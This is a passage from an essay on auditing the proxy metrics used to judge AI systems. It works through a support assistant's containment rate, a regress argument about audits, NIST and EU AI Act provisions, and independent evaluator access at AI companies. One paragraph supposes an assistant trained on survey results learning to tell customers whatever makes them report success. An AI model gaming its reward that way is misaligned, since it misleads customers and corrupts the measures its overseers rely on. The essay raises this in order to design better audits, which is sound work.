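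For containment, another of Manheim's suggestions, to stop maximising the metric, seems more practical than these. The company could require containment of 70% and give no credit for anything higher. Above that level, nobody would gain by keeping a customer with the assistant when the customer needs an employee. Limits also have side effects. After regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. The support team might likewise stop improving the assistant at 70%, unless the company also rewards confirmed solutions.

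### Does the audit need an audit?

The company checks containment against follow-up calls. But customers may say that a problem is gone out of politeness, so perhaps someone should check the calls against expert reviews, and the expert reviews against something else. Stated in full, the worry is this:

1. An operator may rely on a measure only if someone has audited it.
2. Every audit of a measure compares it with another measure.
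3. Relying on an audit means relying on that other measure.
4. So the other measure needs an audit as well, which requires a further measure, and so on.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of audits, and checking measures against one another in a circle proves nothing.
6. Therefore no operator may rely on any measure.

Step 4 follows from the first three, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with premise 1, 2, 3 or 5.

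Premise 2 is doubtful for some outcomes. In the trial of the heart drugs, the investigators compared suppressed heartbeats with deaths. Deaths could be miscounted through a clerical error, but a death is the outcome itself and not a sign of it. A repaid loan is similar. Solved support problems are different, because somebody must first decide whether a workaround counts as a solution. That decision depends on what one cares about, and further measurement cannot settle it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recalls the dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected to its unequal rates of false alarms for Black and White defendants, and the developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups. More data would not have settled which standard of fairness should apply. In the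 audit record, the company decides what counts as a solution by defining the outcome as a problem that the customer confirms is gone.

Premise 1 is too strict. An unaudited measure can still provide some evidence, and several can provide a lot if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checks indicates that a new version is worse in 70% of cases where it is worse and in 30% of cases where it isn't. If the odds start out even and all three checks indicate that it is worse, the odds become (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, so three individually poor checks together give a probability of 93%. This also answers premise 5, because agreement between measures proves nothing only if they could all be wrong together.

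Under the same condition, an analyst can even estimate how good each measure is without knowing the outcome in a single case. If three measures each equal the outcome plus an error, and the errors are unrelated, then the correlation between two measures is the product of their correlations with the outcome. Solving for the first measure gives

ρ₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃),

where ρ₁ is its correlation with the outcome and r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the correlations between the measures. Let measure 1 be the phone call, measure 2 an expert's reading of the chat, and measure 3 the absence of repeat contact. With r₁₂ = 0.42, r₁₃ = 0.35 and r₂₃ = 0.30, their correlations with the outcome are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

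The weakness is the assumption that the measures' errors are independent. Confident but wrong advice may convince both the expert and the customer, who then sees no reason to write again. Suppose this shared mistake raises r₂₃ to 0.45. The formula now gives 0.57 for the phone call, 0.73 for the expert and 0.61 for repeat contact. The phone call, which is the best of the three measures, appears to be the worst, and the other two appear better than they are. An auditor couldn't detect this from the three correlations alone. The regress therefore returns as a question about independence, but this question is easier to answer because an auditor can think through how each measure goes wrong. For example, a customer who gives up in disgust probably won't write again and may not answer the phone either, so repeat contact and the phone call can both miss the same failure.

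In practice, an operator can stop when a further check could not change the decision. The follow-up calls put the new version's solution rate for contained chats at 68%. If staff solve 90% of the chats they receive, the new version would need a true rate of 81% to match the old one. The calls would have to understate the new version's rate by 13 points while measuring the old version's rate accurately. Politeness cannot explain that, so the company can reject the new version without auditing the calls. If the measured rate had been only one point below the rate needed, a small error could reverse the decision, and an audit of the calls might be worth paying for.

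This reply also relies on an unaudited belief about how wrong the calls could be, but an upper limit on an error is much easier to defend than an exact figure. The limit can fail when training rewards the system for exploiting the error. If the company started to train the assistant on the results of the calls, the assistant might learn to tell customers things that make them report success, and a margin of 13 points would no longer be safe. How far an operator needs to audit therefore depends on how the results are used, and a new use can make further auditing necessary.

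Vadlamani and colleagues ask "who audits the auditor?" when one AI model checks another, since each checker needs a checker of its own. They propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor continuously estimates the risk that a system violates a stated constraint. This handles chance variation well, but not errors that the labels and the system share.

The problem extends to audits of organisations. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a way to assess how well an organisation builds and runs an AI system, with interview questions, a rubric of best practices and a template for the final report. They tried it on a tool for tagging business documents and one for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging. But they do not try to show that better processes cause better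 outcomes, which they treat as a widely accepted premise. A high score on the process part of the rubric is therefore a still unaudited proxy for a system that serves people well.

### What NIST and the EU ask about metrics

Official texts discuss metrics at length, but mostly call for organisations to choose, record and review them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023.

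| Text | Binding? | What it asks about metrics | Does it require evidence that a metric tracks harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, Measure 1.2 | No | Regularly assess whether metrics are appropriate, and update them | It asks for an assessment but sets no standard of evidence |
| NIST framework, Measure 2.13 | No | Evaluate and document how effective the testing metrics and processes are | The same, though this comes closest to a proxy audit |
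| NIST's recent report on monitoring deployed AI | No | Distinguishes six categories of monitoring | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | No, it requires providers to record and analyse the data |

Measure 1.2 also mentions reports of errors and effects on affected communities, which is the right kind of evidence. A company that compared its metric with such reports would be doing a proxy audit. But the wording of both measures would also allow a company to hold an annual meeting, agree that containment is an appropriate metric, and write that down.

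According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the six categories in the newer NIST report cover whether the system works as intended, its infrastructure, how people interact with it, safety and security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society. An operator can use the list to find areas that have no measure at all, but not to judge whether an existing measure is any good.

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for monitoring it after sale, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system. This is the closest the Act comes to the claim in an audit record, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the metrics are appropriate. Providers must also report serious incidents, and an operator could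 use those reports to check whether its metrics had given any warning.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. An ordinary support assistant would normally not count as high-risk.

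### Who can do the work

Kim and colleagues write that internal auditors may have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may lack critical data. Vadlamani and colleagues list the usual levels of access. A company's own teams can see everything, trusted third parties can see part of the system, and regulators can see part or all of it. Independent researchers, civil society groups and users can generally see only inputs and outputs.

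These levels describe access to the model, but a proxy audit depends more on access to records and customers. An outside auditor can check whether containment tracks solved problems without the support assistant's weights, and even full access to the model would not show which customers still have their problem. The auditor needs to draw a random sample of chats, see the containment flag for each and the version each customer received, and have permission to call the customers. A consumer group could survey customers without the company's help, but it could not match their answers to the flags. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the care-management algorithm because they had both its scores and the patients' later medical records.

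Two AI companies have recently given outside evaluators much more access than usual. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, the organisation that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

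Embedded assessors could audit proxies in ways that other outsiders cannot. They could read a random sample of conversations that a company's automated monitor had passed as harmless and estimate how much the monitor misses. They could also find out how many versions a team compared before it launched the winner. Whether they do so depends on what they choose to examine and, at OpenAI, on the agreed scope. Even an assessor with an employee's access cannot analyse an outcome that the company never collected, such as whether someone who followed a chatbot's advice was better off six months later. The company would have to follow up with users or let the assessor do it.

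Most operators will never have an assessor on site. The support company could ask an analyst from another department, whose bonus does not depend on containment, to keep the record, and hire a survey firm to make the calls. It could also publish the record before each test. Customers and critics would then know that a test was due on 1 March and which result would lead the company to retire the metric, so the company could not quietly drop a bad result.
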